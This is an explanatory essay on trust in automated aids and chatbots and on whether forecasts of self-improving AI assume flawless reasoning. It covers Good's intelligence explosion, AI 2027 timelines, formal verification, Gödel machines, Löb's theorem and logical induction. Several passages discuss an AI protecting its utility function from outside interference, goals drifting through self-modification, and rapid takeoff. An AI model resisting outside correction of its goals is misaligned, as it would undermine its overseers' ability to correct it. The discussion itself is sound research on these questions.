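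In *The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids in a Visual Detection Task* (2002), Mary Dzindolet and colleagues asked participants to judge whether each of 200 photographs contained a camouflaged soldier. Participants expected an automated aid to do better than a human one. But when they later had to stake a reward on either their own answers or the aid's, most chose their own, even after learning that the aid had made half as many errors as they had. Dzindolet attributed this to a "perfect automation schema", an expectation that machines almost never fail, which makes each failure memorable and damaging to trust. In a further study, participants trusted the aid more when the experimenters explained why it might make mistakes, whether or not it deserved the trust.

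Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015) named a similar reaction in *Algorithm Aversion*. In their first experiment, 361 people could earn money by accurately predicting how well business students would do, based on their applications. They had to choose between using their own forecasts and a statistical model's. About two thirds of those who had not seen the model perform chose it, but only about a quarter of those who had seen its forecasts and errors did, although it was more accurate than the participants. This fits the idea that people expect machines to be perfect and are disappointed when they make mistakes. However, participants also said that people were better than the model at learning from mistakes, which would be a reason to forgive a person but not a machine, even if nobody expected the machine to be perfect.

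Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, measured trust before people had seen any errors. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice and guessed again. The researchers calculated how far each person had moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

Participants gave advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed the same number came from other people. The average weight was 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for other people. A weight of 0.45 means that someone who first guessed 150 pounds and was then advised 170 would change the guess to 159. Professional forecasters in national security gave algorithms less weight than lay people did, and this made them less accurate.

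These results are more consistent than the names "aversion" and "appreciation" suggest. People tend to trust an unfamiliar algorithm more than they trust a person, but lose that trust quickly when they see the algorithm make mistakes. If the mistakes are rare or hard to notice, they may never lose it. In *The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a later column for *Communications of the ACM*, Parnas argued that programs that almost always work are dangerous because people learn to depend on them.

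### What people now think of chatbots

Chatbots, which are programs that answer questions in ordinary language, can make mistakes that are hard to notice. Surveys suggest that few people think chatbots are infallible. The Pew Research Center reported in October 2025 that about half of the Americans who get news from chatbots at least sometimes see news there that they think is inaccurate. In another Pew survey that year, 53 per cent of people who had seen AI summaries in search results had at least some trust in them, but only 6 per cent trusted them a lot.

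People often rely on the answers anyway. Nicole Gillespie and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Fewer than half were willing to trust AI. Yet about two thirds of the employees who used it at work said they had relied on its output without checking its accuracy, and 56 per cent said it had led them to make mistakes. Lawyers in several countries have filed court documents with citations that chatbots had invented.

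Users also misjudge the accuracy of individual answers. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues showed people a chatbot's answers and explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Participants overestimated the chatbot's accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

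It is hard to say whether people outside computing trust computers less than they did when the first electronic computers appeared, because the early surveys did not ask whether a computer's conclusions were always true. There is some evidence that trust has fallen more recently. In 17 countries that Gillespie's team surveyed both before and after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, people became less trusting of AI and more worried about it, even as more of them used it. Very few people now say that computers are always right, but there is little evidence that many ever believed it, and people clearly still have the habit of accepting a computer's answer without checking it.

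## Did forecasts of self-improving AI assume flawless reasoning?

*Recursive self-improvement* is a process in which an AI improves its own design and the improved version improves it further. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) describes self-improving software as a dream that computer scientists have had since the field began. Most forecasts of this process are based on speed, copying, extra hardware and programs' ability to edit code rather than on flawless reasoning, even though each round builds on the last and an early mistake could spoil everything after it. Reliability matters mainly to a separate claim, that a machine could rewrite itself many times without changing its goals.

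### Good's argument

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had been chief statistician in Turing's wartime codebreaking team, published the classic argument in 1965. (Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the idea to a paper Good wrote in 1959.) Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
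2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still. There would be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

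Freedom from error is not among the premises. The definition compares the machine with clever people, who make mistakes. Avoiding mistakes is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses everybody at every such activity must make fewer mistakes than the most careful person, but it could still make some.

The fourth step is the doubtful one. The explosion, which Good thought unquestionable, happens only if each machine's extra ability is enough to find the next improvement. If improvements become harder to find faster than the machines become better at finding them, progress slows down, even if the machines never make a mistake. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) about this problem. In the post announcing it, *New report*, he asked what returns a mind gets from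 investing in its own intelligence, and whether the process would "die out or blow up".

Good did not have a logic engine in mind either. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a vast network of artificial neurons, and he thought its designers would need to understand more about the human brain. He credited machines with an advantage in "speed and accuracy for routine calculation" and people with an advantage in imagination, but he did not use the accuracy of machines as a premise. MIRI's researchers did not add such a premise when they restated his argument decades later. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, describes machines that make themselves smarter and then notice further opportunities for improvement.

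### What machines were supposed to be better at

Some later lists of the advantages an AI might have over people include reliability. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, a chapter printed in 2007, Yudkowsky (2002) wrote that existing computer programs can do repetitive work without boredom, and can carry out long, complex tasks without the errors people make when they get distracted or try to hold too much in mind. This is close to the popular picture of the computer, but Yudkowsky immediately warned that such advantages "will not necessarily carry over to real AI". In his view, a real AI would no more be a computer program than a human is a cell, and should not be expected to behave like a stereotypical computer.

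Yudkowsky then listed the advantages of minds in general, most of which concern speed, size and access to the mind's own workings. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a chip can execute billions of steps one after another. An AI could also add hardware. Yudkowsky estimated that the capacity of the prefrontal cortex, relative to other primates, grew about sixfold over the five million years that led to modern humans. If computing power doubles every 18 months, it grows sixfold in 3.9 years. AIs might share memories and skills directly, and one might have a sense for code comparable to human sight. Yudkowsky likened human programmers to blind painters who put down one pixel at a time, and thought that an AI with the right sense could beat them at programming before it matched them in general intelligence. The item on the list closest to reliability is the hardware's ability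 to calculate very precisely and copy data without loss.

Yudkowsky counted reliability as a probable human advantage. He wrote that "we are proven software" because people have a long history as intelligent beings. He expected a young self-improving AI to be rather stupid, able to change only small parts of itself and only where programmers had supplied a clear measure of success. His earlier *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) also seems to assume a fallible reasoner, since it has a section on layered mistake detection and another on mistakes that an AI makes without malice.

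Kaj Sotala's "Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds" (2012) sorts the advantages into four groups. Three are better hardware, the ability to improve one's own design, and easier cooperation, which includes making copies and passing on skills. The fourth covers human handicaps that a digital mind might escape, such as faulty rules of thumb and a tendency to believe whatever is socially convenient. These handicaps can lead to wrong conclusions, but a machine without human biases could still have biases of its own.

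In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists reliability among the advantages of hardware. Transistors are more reliable than neurons, so a digital brain would need less duplication to guard against noise, and it would not tire after a few hours of work. Noise and fatigue cause errors of functioning, in Turing's sense. Bostrom also lists faster and more numerous components, greater storage, and software that its owners can edit and copy. An AI with all these advantages could still draw false conclusions from its evidence.

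Sotala's paper also covers *uploads*, hypothetical copies of human brains that run on computers. An upload would make the same reasoning mistakes as the person it was copied from, but someone could run it faster, copy it a thousand times, or experiment with its design. Forecasts based on uploads therefore don't assume flawless reasoning, or even better reasoning than a human's.

### Correct code

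Steve Omohundro came closer to promising a machine without errors. *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (Omohundro, 2007) begins with a list of software disasters, including the Ariane 5 failure, the radiation overdoses that 28 patients received in Panama in 2000, and the 2003 blackout that cut off power to 50 million people in North America. Programmers were slow as well as careless. A standard estimating tool predicted that a million-line program would take one person about 5,600 months to write, or about nine lines per working day.

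Omohundro's experience had persuaded him that people should not decide whether code is correct. He had helped develop a programming language called pSather, whose supporting software included about 30 lines of simple code. Fifteen researchers and graduate students examined those lines over about six months before anyone noticed that an unusual sequence of events could make them fail. He concluded that "software should not be written by people", least of all where safety depends on it.

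He proposed that AI systems should write it instead. Someone would give the system a precise description of the problem, the likelihood of each kind of input, and a description of the hardware. The system would return code that ran as fast as possible on average, with a proof that the code solved the problem. A *self-improving system*, in his terms, would apply the same methods to itself. It would have a formal model of its program, its logic and its hardware, and could change any part of itself to improve its performance.

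The proof would show only that the code met its specification. Parnas had argued in 1985 that nobody could write a specification worth trusting for a large system, and Omohundro's proposal does not remove that difficulty. The system could also make errors of conclusion. Omohundro explained that it would usually have to choose without full information, so it would estimate probabilities, act on them and revise them after seeing the results. It would learn from experience what inputs to expect and how well its hardware performed. This is Turing's scientific induction, which must sometimes produce false results, so Omohundro's machine would hold some mistaken beliefs about the world even though it wrote correct programs.

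Omohundro also used a theorem published by the AI researcher Marcus Hutter in 2002. Hutter described a program that can solve any well-defined problem and, for large enough problems, takes at most about five times as long as the fastest method. It spends most of its time running the best method it has found so far, and the rest searching for a proof that another method is better. Omohundro granted that the program was not directly practical. It depends on trustworthy proofs, because a faulty one might lead it to switch to a faster method that gives wrong answers.

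Near the end of the lecture, Omohundro quoted Good on the intelligence explosion, but he had his own reason for expecting self-improvement. He argued that an AI that acts to achieve goals would achieve more of them if it became more capable, so almost any such AI would want to improve itself. "The Basic AI Drives" sets out his argument at length. The argument has little to do with correct code, because an AI needs only to recognise that improvement would help in order to want it. If the AI often made mistakes when editing itself, however, the expected benefit would be smaller, and a sensible AI might decide to leave some parts of itself alone.

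### What happens without reliability

One way to test how much these forecasts depend on reliability is to imagine an AI that reaches wrong conclusions about as often as a skilled person doing the same work, but keeps all its other advantages. It would still be faster than a person, so it would make mistakes faster, but it could also check its work faster.

Frequent mistakes do not prevent a designer from making progress if somebody tests the designs. Suppose that only one in ten of an AI's proposed changes to itself is an improvement, which makes it 1 per cent better, while the other nine each make it 1 per cent worse. If it adopted them all, it would soon ruin itself. Now suppose that it tests each change, and that the test passes 90 per cent of the good changes and 5 per cent of the bad ones. The average effect of a proposal on the logarithm of its ability is then

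0.1 × 0.9 × ln(1.01) + 0.9 × 0.05 × ln(0.99) ≈ 0.00044

This is small but positive. If good ideas stayed equally common and equally valuable, the AI would typically be about 56 per cent better after 1,000 proposals and about 84 times better after 10,000. That assumption is generous, and Good's fourth step also depends on it. If the test passed 10 per cent of the bad changes instead of 5, the gains would disappear.

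Natural selection is an extreme example of progress by trial and error. Yudkowsky's *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* described it as designing and testing without any intelligence, since mutations are random. It produced the human brain anyway, though very slowly. An AI that was usually wrong about how to improve itself could still do much better than chance.

Reasoning errors reduce the benefits of copying an AI more than the benefits of speeding it up. A thousand copies can do a thousand times as much work, but they share the same blind spots, so their agreement would be weak evidence that they were right. An AI company would get the extra labour predicted in the forecasts, but not the independent criticism that a thousand different people would provide.

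Extra hardware would still be useful, and so would code that the AI can edit, at least where tests show whether an edit worked. Progress would be harder where mistakes take years to appear, or where nobody can say what would count as success.

### What Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about

If the early forecasts had tacitly depended on flawless machines, a determined critic might well have pointed this out. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated self-improving AI with Yudkowsky on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in late 2008, and MIRI published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was their name for the idea that one AI might improve so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world within days or weeks.

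Hanson thought this unlikely, mostly for economic reasons. Growth usually comes from many small innovations, and no single group makes more than a fraction of them. Innovators also sell their ideas, or rivals copy them, so a project that tried to do everything itself would fall behind projects that traded. He suspected that an AI's abilities would depend less on a clever design than on how much it knew, and that acquiring that knowledge would take a long time. He also complained that Yudkowsky relied on abstract concepts, such as recursion, that nobody had tested on familiar cases.

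Even a machine that never made a mistake would face these difficulties. It would still need to learn facts about the world, and it might still be unable to out-invent everybody else put together. Hanson himself expected explosive growth from minds that would make ordinary human errors. He predicted that uploads, which he called emulations, would bring about an economy that doubled in size every few weeks or months. He disagreed with Yudkowsky mainly about whether one project would get far ahead of the others.

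In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, one of his posts from the debate, Yudkowsky asked how much faster Intel's engineers would improve their chips if they had computers from ten years in the future. He thought it would be a serious mistake to expect progress ten times as fast, because the engineers would still think at the same speed. But if an AI ran on the chips it was designing, each new chip would also speed up its thinking.

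Suppose that such an AI takes 18 months to design a chip twice as fast as its current one. It then needs 9 months for the next doubling, 4.5 months for the one after that, and so on. The total time approaches 36 months however many doublings there are:

18 + 9 + 4.5 + 2.25 + … = 36

No real machine could follow this series to its end, because chips have physical limits, but the arithmetic is useful for testing the effect of errors. If the AI spends half its time finding and repairing its own mistakes, each step takes twice as long and the total becomes 72 months, so the explosion arrives later but is otherwise the same.

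A delay that doesn't shrink as the AI gets faster has a larger effect on the forecast. Suppose the AI can find some of its mistakes only by having a factory build and test each chip, which takes three months no matter how fast the AI thinks. The total time no longer approaches a limit. Eventually the thinking takes almost no time, and speed doubles about once every three months. That is still far faster than the chip industry has ever managed, but it is steady exponential growth instead of a runaway. An infallible designer could skip the test, so reliability does affect the most extreme forecasts of speed, because experiments take time. People who expect slower progress also cite this as one of the ordinary obstacles.

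The table sets out how the main claims fare if the AI makes as many mistakes as a skilled person.

| Claim | What it rests on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Good: machines that design better machines cause an intelligence explosion | Ability greater than that of human designers; continuing returns | Stands, but errors slow it down |
| Yudkowsky, in 2002: a mind that can rewrite itself could far surpass people | Speed, added hardware, sharing of skills, access to its own code | Stands |
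| Sotala: digital minds would have large advantages | Speed, copying, self-modification, escape from human biases | Mostly stands; the part about biases weakens |
| Bostrom: machine intelligence could greatly exceed human intelligence | Faster and more numerous components, editable and copyable software | Stands |
| Omohundro: AI should write software that is provably correct | Trustworthy proofs and specifications | Falls |
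| Omohundro: AIs with goals would want to improve themselves | Recognising that greater ability helps | Stands, but weakens where self-editing is risky |
| Yudkowsky, in 2006: an AI could prove that its self-modifications preserve its goals | Extremely reliable verification | Falls as a guarantee |

### Keeping the same goals

Yudkowsky (2006) made the claim in the last row in a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, published in 2008. He was responding to the argument that nobody could build a friendly AI because a powerful AI would rewrite its code to remove any constraints. He replied that being able to change one's goals does not make one want to. He would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he currently prefers that people not die.

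That left the possibility of changing one's goals by accident. Yudkowsky pointed to the makers of computer chips, who can't easily repair a chip once they have sold it and who sometimes prove its design correct. An engineer chooses the intermediate results to prove, a complex program looks for the proof of each, and a much simpler program checks every step. Human readers would miss errors in a proof of ten billion steps, but he wrote that a formal proof of that length was just as reliable as one of ten. An AI might combine the engineer's ability to find good designs with the machine's ability to check them, and use both whenever it modified itself. Yudkowsky called this "one way" a true AI might keep its goals knowably stable, and said that he would not explore the idea in detail. (He mentioned a related design, Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine.)

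Logically, a long proof is as conclusive as a short one if every step is valid. In practice, a physical machine has to check the steps. If it wrongly accepted one invalid step in 10¹⁵, it would still almost certainly reject a flawed proof, whether the proof contained one invalid step or ten billion. A bug in the checker is more worrying, because it could let the same invalid step through every time. Yudkowsky was relying on the checker being simple enough for people to get right, which is a much more modest hope than expecting a machine to reason perfectly about everything.

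He needed such reliability because small risks add up over many self-modifications, as they do over the steps of a long calculation. If each modification independently had a one in a million chance of damaging the AI's goals, the goals would have a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving a thousand modifications, but essentially no chance of surviving a billion. For a 99 per cent chance of surviving a billion, the risk from each modification would have to be below about one in a hundred billion.

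Ordinary mistakes are easier to undo than changes to an AI's goals. If a change makes an AI worse at mathematics, it can notice the drop in its scores and restore the earlier version. A change to its goals might not lower its score on any test of ability, and the AI would see the change as an improvement because it would be judging by the new goals. Yudkowsky has drawn this distinction, and has accepted that an AI could prove things about its own code but not about the outside world, where he expected it to make mistakes and learn from them.

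Danielle Fong, in a comment on the forum LessWrong, doubted that proof could do even this much. She quoted Yudkowsky's claim that a cleanly designed AI could make "a billion sequential upgrades" with guarantees of correctness. Fong accepted that an AI might prove how a change, such as a larger memory, would affect one part in isolation. But it might not be able to prove that the change would be an improvement once that part interacted with the rest of the AI and an unpredictable environment. This is a good objection to a guarantee of steady improvement, but a weaker one to the narrower hope that the AI could prove it had left its goals unchanged. That proof would still require somebody to have written the goals down precisely enough for the AI to reason about them.

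Without near-perfect verification, nobody can promise that an AI's goals will stay the same through very many changes. They might last anyway, for example if the AI makes fewer changes, keeps old versions to compare with new ones, or lets people inspect each change. The forum draft *levels of ai self improvement* suggests that an AI would usually prefer gradual changes because radical ones, despite offering larger gains, are more likely to make it stop working or lose its alignment with human goals.

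Omohundro also argued that a self-improving AI would strongly prefer to protect its *utility function*, the formal statement of what it values, from outside interference and accidental change. The AI could still fail to protect it, just as people sometimes suffer brain damage despite having good reasons to avoid it.

A fallible AI could therefore rapidly become far more capable while its goals drifted in directions that neither its makers nor its earlier versions would have chosen. Dropping the assumption that an AI can modify itself reliably removes a source of reassurance from Yudkowsky's chapter but leaves the forecast of rapid progress largely intact.

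### Forecasting from measured progress

Forecasters can now measure AI systems, so they no longer have to reason only from what an ideal machine might do. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, is best known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superhuman during 2027. When it published the scenario, the group thought 2027 was the most likely single year, but its median estimates were somewhat later. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress was about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. By July, with more data, they put it at about 75 per cent.

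These forecasts express reliability as a success rate. One of the group's milestones is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. To predict when it would arrive, the group used the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete at a given success rate. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explained that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, had kept the required success rate at 80 per cent but lowered his median estimate of the required task length, from tasks that take a skilled person three years to tasks that take one. An AI that met this standard could fail at a fifth of such tasks and still replace a company's engineers.

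In August the group adopted a more direct method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledged that nobody knew what task length an Automated Coder required, or whether any finite length would be enough. They preferred to start from *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. They estimated how long uplift minus one takes to double, and extended the trend. For example, if AI currently made engineers 1.5 times as fast and uplift minus one doubled every six months, they would be twice as fast after six months, three times after a year and five times after 18 months.

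The group's forecasts then changed sharply. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) started from an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR thought that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have been surprising, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. The forecasters took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. (This makes sense if the 80 per cent is a share of the logarithm, since 2^0.8 is about 1.74.) That put the acceleration five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although the group's earlier comparison, which averaged many measures, had shown the world behind it.

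In the update, all the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. The term means roughly an AI that a company would choose on its own over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Before the update, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also give AI a 35 to 65 per cent chance of beating top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

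This way of forecasting does not assume flawless AI, because a measured speed-up already accounts for the time lost to mistakes. When an AI writes faulty code and an engineer spends an afternoon repairing it, the measured speed-up is smaller. If AI is measured to make research 1.7 times as fast, that figure includes the time people spent finding and correcting its errors.

The estimate can still be wrong about errors that nobody has found. An experiment with a subtle flaw might count as progress for months before researchers find the flaw and have to start again. Extending the trend also assumes that checking will not become a much larger burden as AI takes on work that people find harder to judge. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported that many people remained sceptical, while others, including the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, also expected very rapid progress soon.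 The update warned that it had been published in a hurry and might contain modelling errors, but judged these very unlikely to overturn its main conclusions.

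## Can proof guarantee what an AI system will do?

*Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a program or design meets its specification. A proof can cover every input a program might receive, not just the ones somebody tested. Yudkowsky's idea that an AI might keep its goals through a very long series of self-modifications depended on such proofs. By then computer scientists had been arguing for almost thirty years about what these proofs are worth. They mostly had ordinary programs in mind, which are much simpler than AI systems and do not rewrite themselves.

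### Proving ordinary programs correct

A specification can leave out something that everybody took for granted. For example, a specification for a sorting program might require only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement, and a proof that it does would be valid. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input.

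In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that proof could not do for programming what it had done for mathematics. They pointed out that mathematicians do not believe a theorem just because someone has published a proof. Mathematicians explain the proof to one another, look for counterexamples and use the result in other work, and they find mistakes in the process. They argued that nobody would do this for a proof that a payroll program is correct, because the proof would be enormously long and dull. They also doubted that the specification of a real system would be much simpler than the program itself.

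Proof checkers answered the objection that proofs depend on human readers. A *proof checker* is a program, such as Lean, that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. If the checker is correct, nobody needs to read the proof. People still have to read the specification, and no checker can determine whether it describes what they want.

The philosopher James Fetzer objected on other grounds in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). A proof is about what Turing called an abstract machine, which cannot break down. A running program is a physical process in a particular computer, and we can learn only from experience whether that computer behaves like the abstract one. Ten computer scientists, including Nancy Leveson, wrote an angry letter to the journal that published it. They thought Fetzer was attacking a claim that nobody in the field made. He was right about the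 limits of proof, but proofs are still useful, just as an engineer's calculations are useful even though real bridges differ from idealised ones.

A program that has been proved correct can still fail on a real computer. In 2006 the programmer Joshua Bloch reported a bug in a search routine he had written for the Java language, modelled on a textbook program whose author had proved it correct. The routine finds the middle of a list by adding the positions of the two ends and halving the sum. This always works in mathematics, but in Java a sum above 2,147,483,647 wraps round to a negative number, so the routine failed on lists of more than about a billion items. The textbook proof had assumed numbers with no upper limit. Engineers had made a similar oversight on the Ariane 5 rocket.

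Compilers, which translate code written by people into instructions for a processor, provide some of the best evidence of what proof achieves in practice. Xavier Leroy and colleagues at the French research institute INRIA built a compiler called CompCert and used a proof checker to show that its main stages preserve a program's meaning. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang and colleagues compiled randomly generated programs with several compilers and checked whether the results differed. In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning. In CompCert, they found such errors only in parts that the proof did not cover. A version of CompCert from early 2011 was the only compiler they tested in which they found none, despite spending six years of processor time looking.

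CompCert also had a bug that its proof could not have prevented. The formal description of one processor omitted a limit on the size of number that fits in an instruction, so CompCert sometimes produced instructions that the processor could not carry out, which the next program in the chain rejected. Pedro Fonseca and colleagues (2017) similarly found 16 bugs in three verified systems for coordinating groups of computers. All were in unverified code, specifications or verification tools, and none were in the protocols that the developers had proved correct.

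### The Gödel machine

An AI that rewrites itself is a harder case, because someone must prove each new version correct. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposed that the AI should do this itself. His design works as follows:

1. The machine starts with a program that does some job, perhaps badly, and another program that searches for proofs. It divides its time between them.
2. It also starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, how its surroundings might respond to it, and its utility function, such as the total reward it will receive during its life.
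3. The search program generates possible changes to the machine's code, and builds proofs from the axioms using fixed rules that leave no room for an invalid step.
4. It looks for a proof that making a particular change now would lead to higher expected utility than keeping the present code and continuing to search.
5. As soon as it finds such a proof, the machine makes the change, which may replace any of its software, including the search program.

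If r(t) is the reward at time t, T is the end of the machine's life and E is an average weighted by probability, the machine needs a proof that

E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T), if it switches] > E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T), if it keeps searching]

The right-hand side includes the value of any better change the machine might find later, so the machine never makes a change when waiting would be worth more. Schmidhuber therefore called each change globally optimal, provided that the axioms are consistent. The machine could replace its utility function, but only after proving that the replacement would be better according to the old one.

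Schmidhuber accepted that the machine could be wrong about the world. It calculates expected rewards from the probabilities in its axioms, and it can be unlucky or start with bad axioms. He also noted that all physical hardware makes errors, so a realistic version would have to treat its theorems as only probably true.

Nobody has built a useful Gödel machine, partly because its search for proofs would take too long. The search runs programs that write proofs, and gives longer programs a smaller share of its time. If the programming language has 100 instructions and the shortest useful program is 20 instructions long, that program's share is 100⁻²⁰, or one part in 10⁴⁰. A computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second would need more than 20,000 times the age of the universe to run a single step of that program.

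A better search method could be vastly faster, and AI systems have recently proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. But somebody would still have to write down axioms from which it follows that a change will help. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the fridge is empty at eight in the evening and the shops close at half past eight. He thought a machine should easily be able to prove that it ought to leave for the supermarket at once. To do this, it would need axioms about shops, roads and fridges, and believable probabilities for everything that might go wrong.

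Code presents the same difficulty. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) concludes that it is impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI programming assistant are beneficial. Even the effect of adding a tool for running tests, which seems bound to help, depends on how the underlying language model was trained and what it is working on, and a tool designed for one set-up may confuse an assistant in another. People often improve things they cannot reason about exactly, by trying changes and keeping the ones that work. This counts against Schmidhuber's earlier argument that if no proof exists that a change is useful, "humans cannot do much either".

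### Löb's theorem and the trustworthy successor

A Gödel machine that replaced its search program would hand over all later decisions to the new code. To show that the switch was safe, it might have to reason about proofs the new code had not yet found. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 makes such reasoning difficult.

Let T be a consistent set of axioms and rules, strong enough for arithmetic, and write □P for "T proves P". Löb's theorem is:

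If T proves (□P → P), then T proves P.

The statement □P → P means "if T proves P, then P is true". T can prove this statement only when it can also prove P itself. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) says that a proof system cannot trust itself "except when it already knows the answer".

The proof is short:

1. Using Gödel's method, write down a sentence L that amounts to "if T proves L, then P".
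2. Suppose that T proves L. T can check its own proofs, so it also proves that it proves L. Together with L, this yields P. T can carry out this whole argument itself, so it proves □L → □P.
3. By assumption, T proves □P → P. Combining this with step 2, T proves □L → P.
4. That is exactly what L amounts to, so T has proved L.
5. T can check that proof too, so it proves □L. By step 3, it proves P.

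Let P be "0 = 1", the sentence that Turing's imaginary machine typed over and over. If T could prove that it never proves a falsehood, it would prove □(0 = 1) → (0 = 1), and by Löb's theorem it would then prove 0 = 1. This gives Gödel's result that such a system cannot prove its own consistency.

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied the theorem to self-modifying AI in a 2013 paper, which Yudkowsky announced in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. They called an agent *tiling* if it would approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. Suppose that an agent takes an action b only if it can prove in T that b will achieve its goal G. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same system T, but finds proofs faster. The agent knows that the successor will do b only if T proves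 that b achieves G. To conclude that b really will achieve G, it needs

□(b → G) → (b → G)

for every action b that the successor might take. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for actions that it can already prove will achieve G. The agent would have to approve every one of the successor's actions in advance, which defeats the purpose of building something cleverer. The obstacle does not come from any risk of a mistake. It remains even if T never proves a falsehood and both agents follow their rules perfectly.

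One way around the problem is to give the successor a weaker proof system. An agent can approve a successor by assuming that everything the successor's system proves is true. The successor lacks that assumption about its own system, so it can approve only a still weaker agent. An agent that starts with a thousand such assumptions, each covering the system below it, can approve a chain of a thousand successors, the last of which cannot approve any. Starting with a billion would allow a longer chain, but each successor could still prove less than the one before, which would be a strange way for an AI to improve itself.

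Nik Weaver discussed two other ways around the problem in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013). The first agent could forbid the second to act, so that it only helped with proofs, or the designers could restrict which parts of its code a machine may rewrite. Either restriction would make the AI less useful. The theorem still allows some self-improvement. For example, an agent can approve code that runs twice as fast if it proves that the new code gives the same answers as the old.

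The Löbian obstacle may matter less for AI systems that act on probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that it does not apply to them. Armstrong did not show that such systems would keep their properties when they built successors, but the paper sketches some conditions under which they would. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) changes the logic instead. It shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can form sentences about their own beliefs, and it proposes two that avoid the problem.

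### Uncertainty about logic

MIRI studied such problems because its researchers did not think testing was enough. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) describes an experiment in which a computer searched for a circuit that would produce a regular electrical signal. It found one that used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. The search would not have found this solution in a simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant. A more intelligent system might find strategies even further from anything its designers had imagined, so before relying on one, MIRI's researchers wanted to understand why it would behave well.

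The research agenda did not call for a proof of every line of code, and it left out program verification because other researchers were already working on it. It compared its aim to Claude Shannon's 1950 work on chess, which described perfect play as a search through a tree of moves. No computer can search the whole tree, but the description helps programmers understand why practical shortcuts work.

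MIRI's researchers wanted a similar description of good reasoning under *logical uncertainty*, uncertainty about what follows from facts one already knows. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows everything that follows from those facts (logical omniscience), so it cannot describe a mathematician who is 70 per cent sure that an unproved conjecture is true.

Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a solution in *Logical Induction* (2016). *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains it with a stock market. Each logical statement has a share worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Each day, the reasoner sets a price at which it will buy or sell each share. A price of 50 cents means it considers the statement 50 per cent likely.

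A reasoner is a *logical inductor* if, roughly, no efficiently computable trading strategy that risks only a limited amount of money can make unlimited profits from it. For example, about one in ten of the far-off decimal digits of pi appears to be 7. If the reasoner kept paying 20 cents for a share in each statement that a particular one of these digits is 7, a trader could sell it those shares and pay out only 10 cents on average. The trader's profits would grow without limit, so a logical inductor must eventually bring its prices close to 10 cents, unless it has time to calculate the digits.

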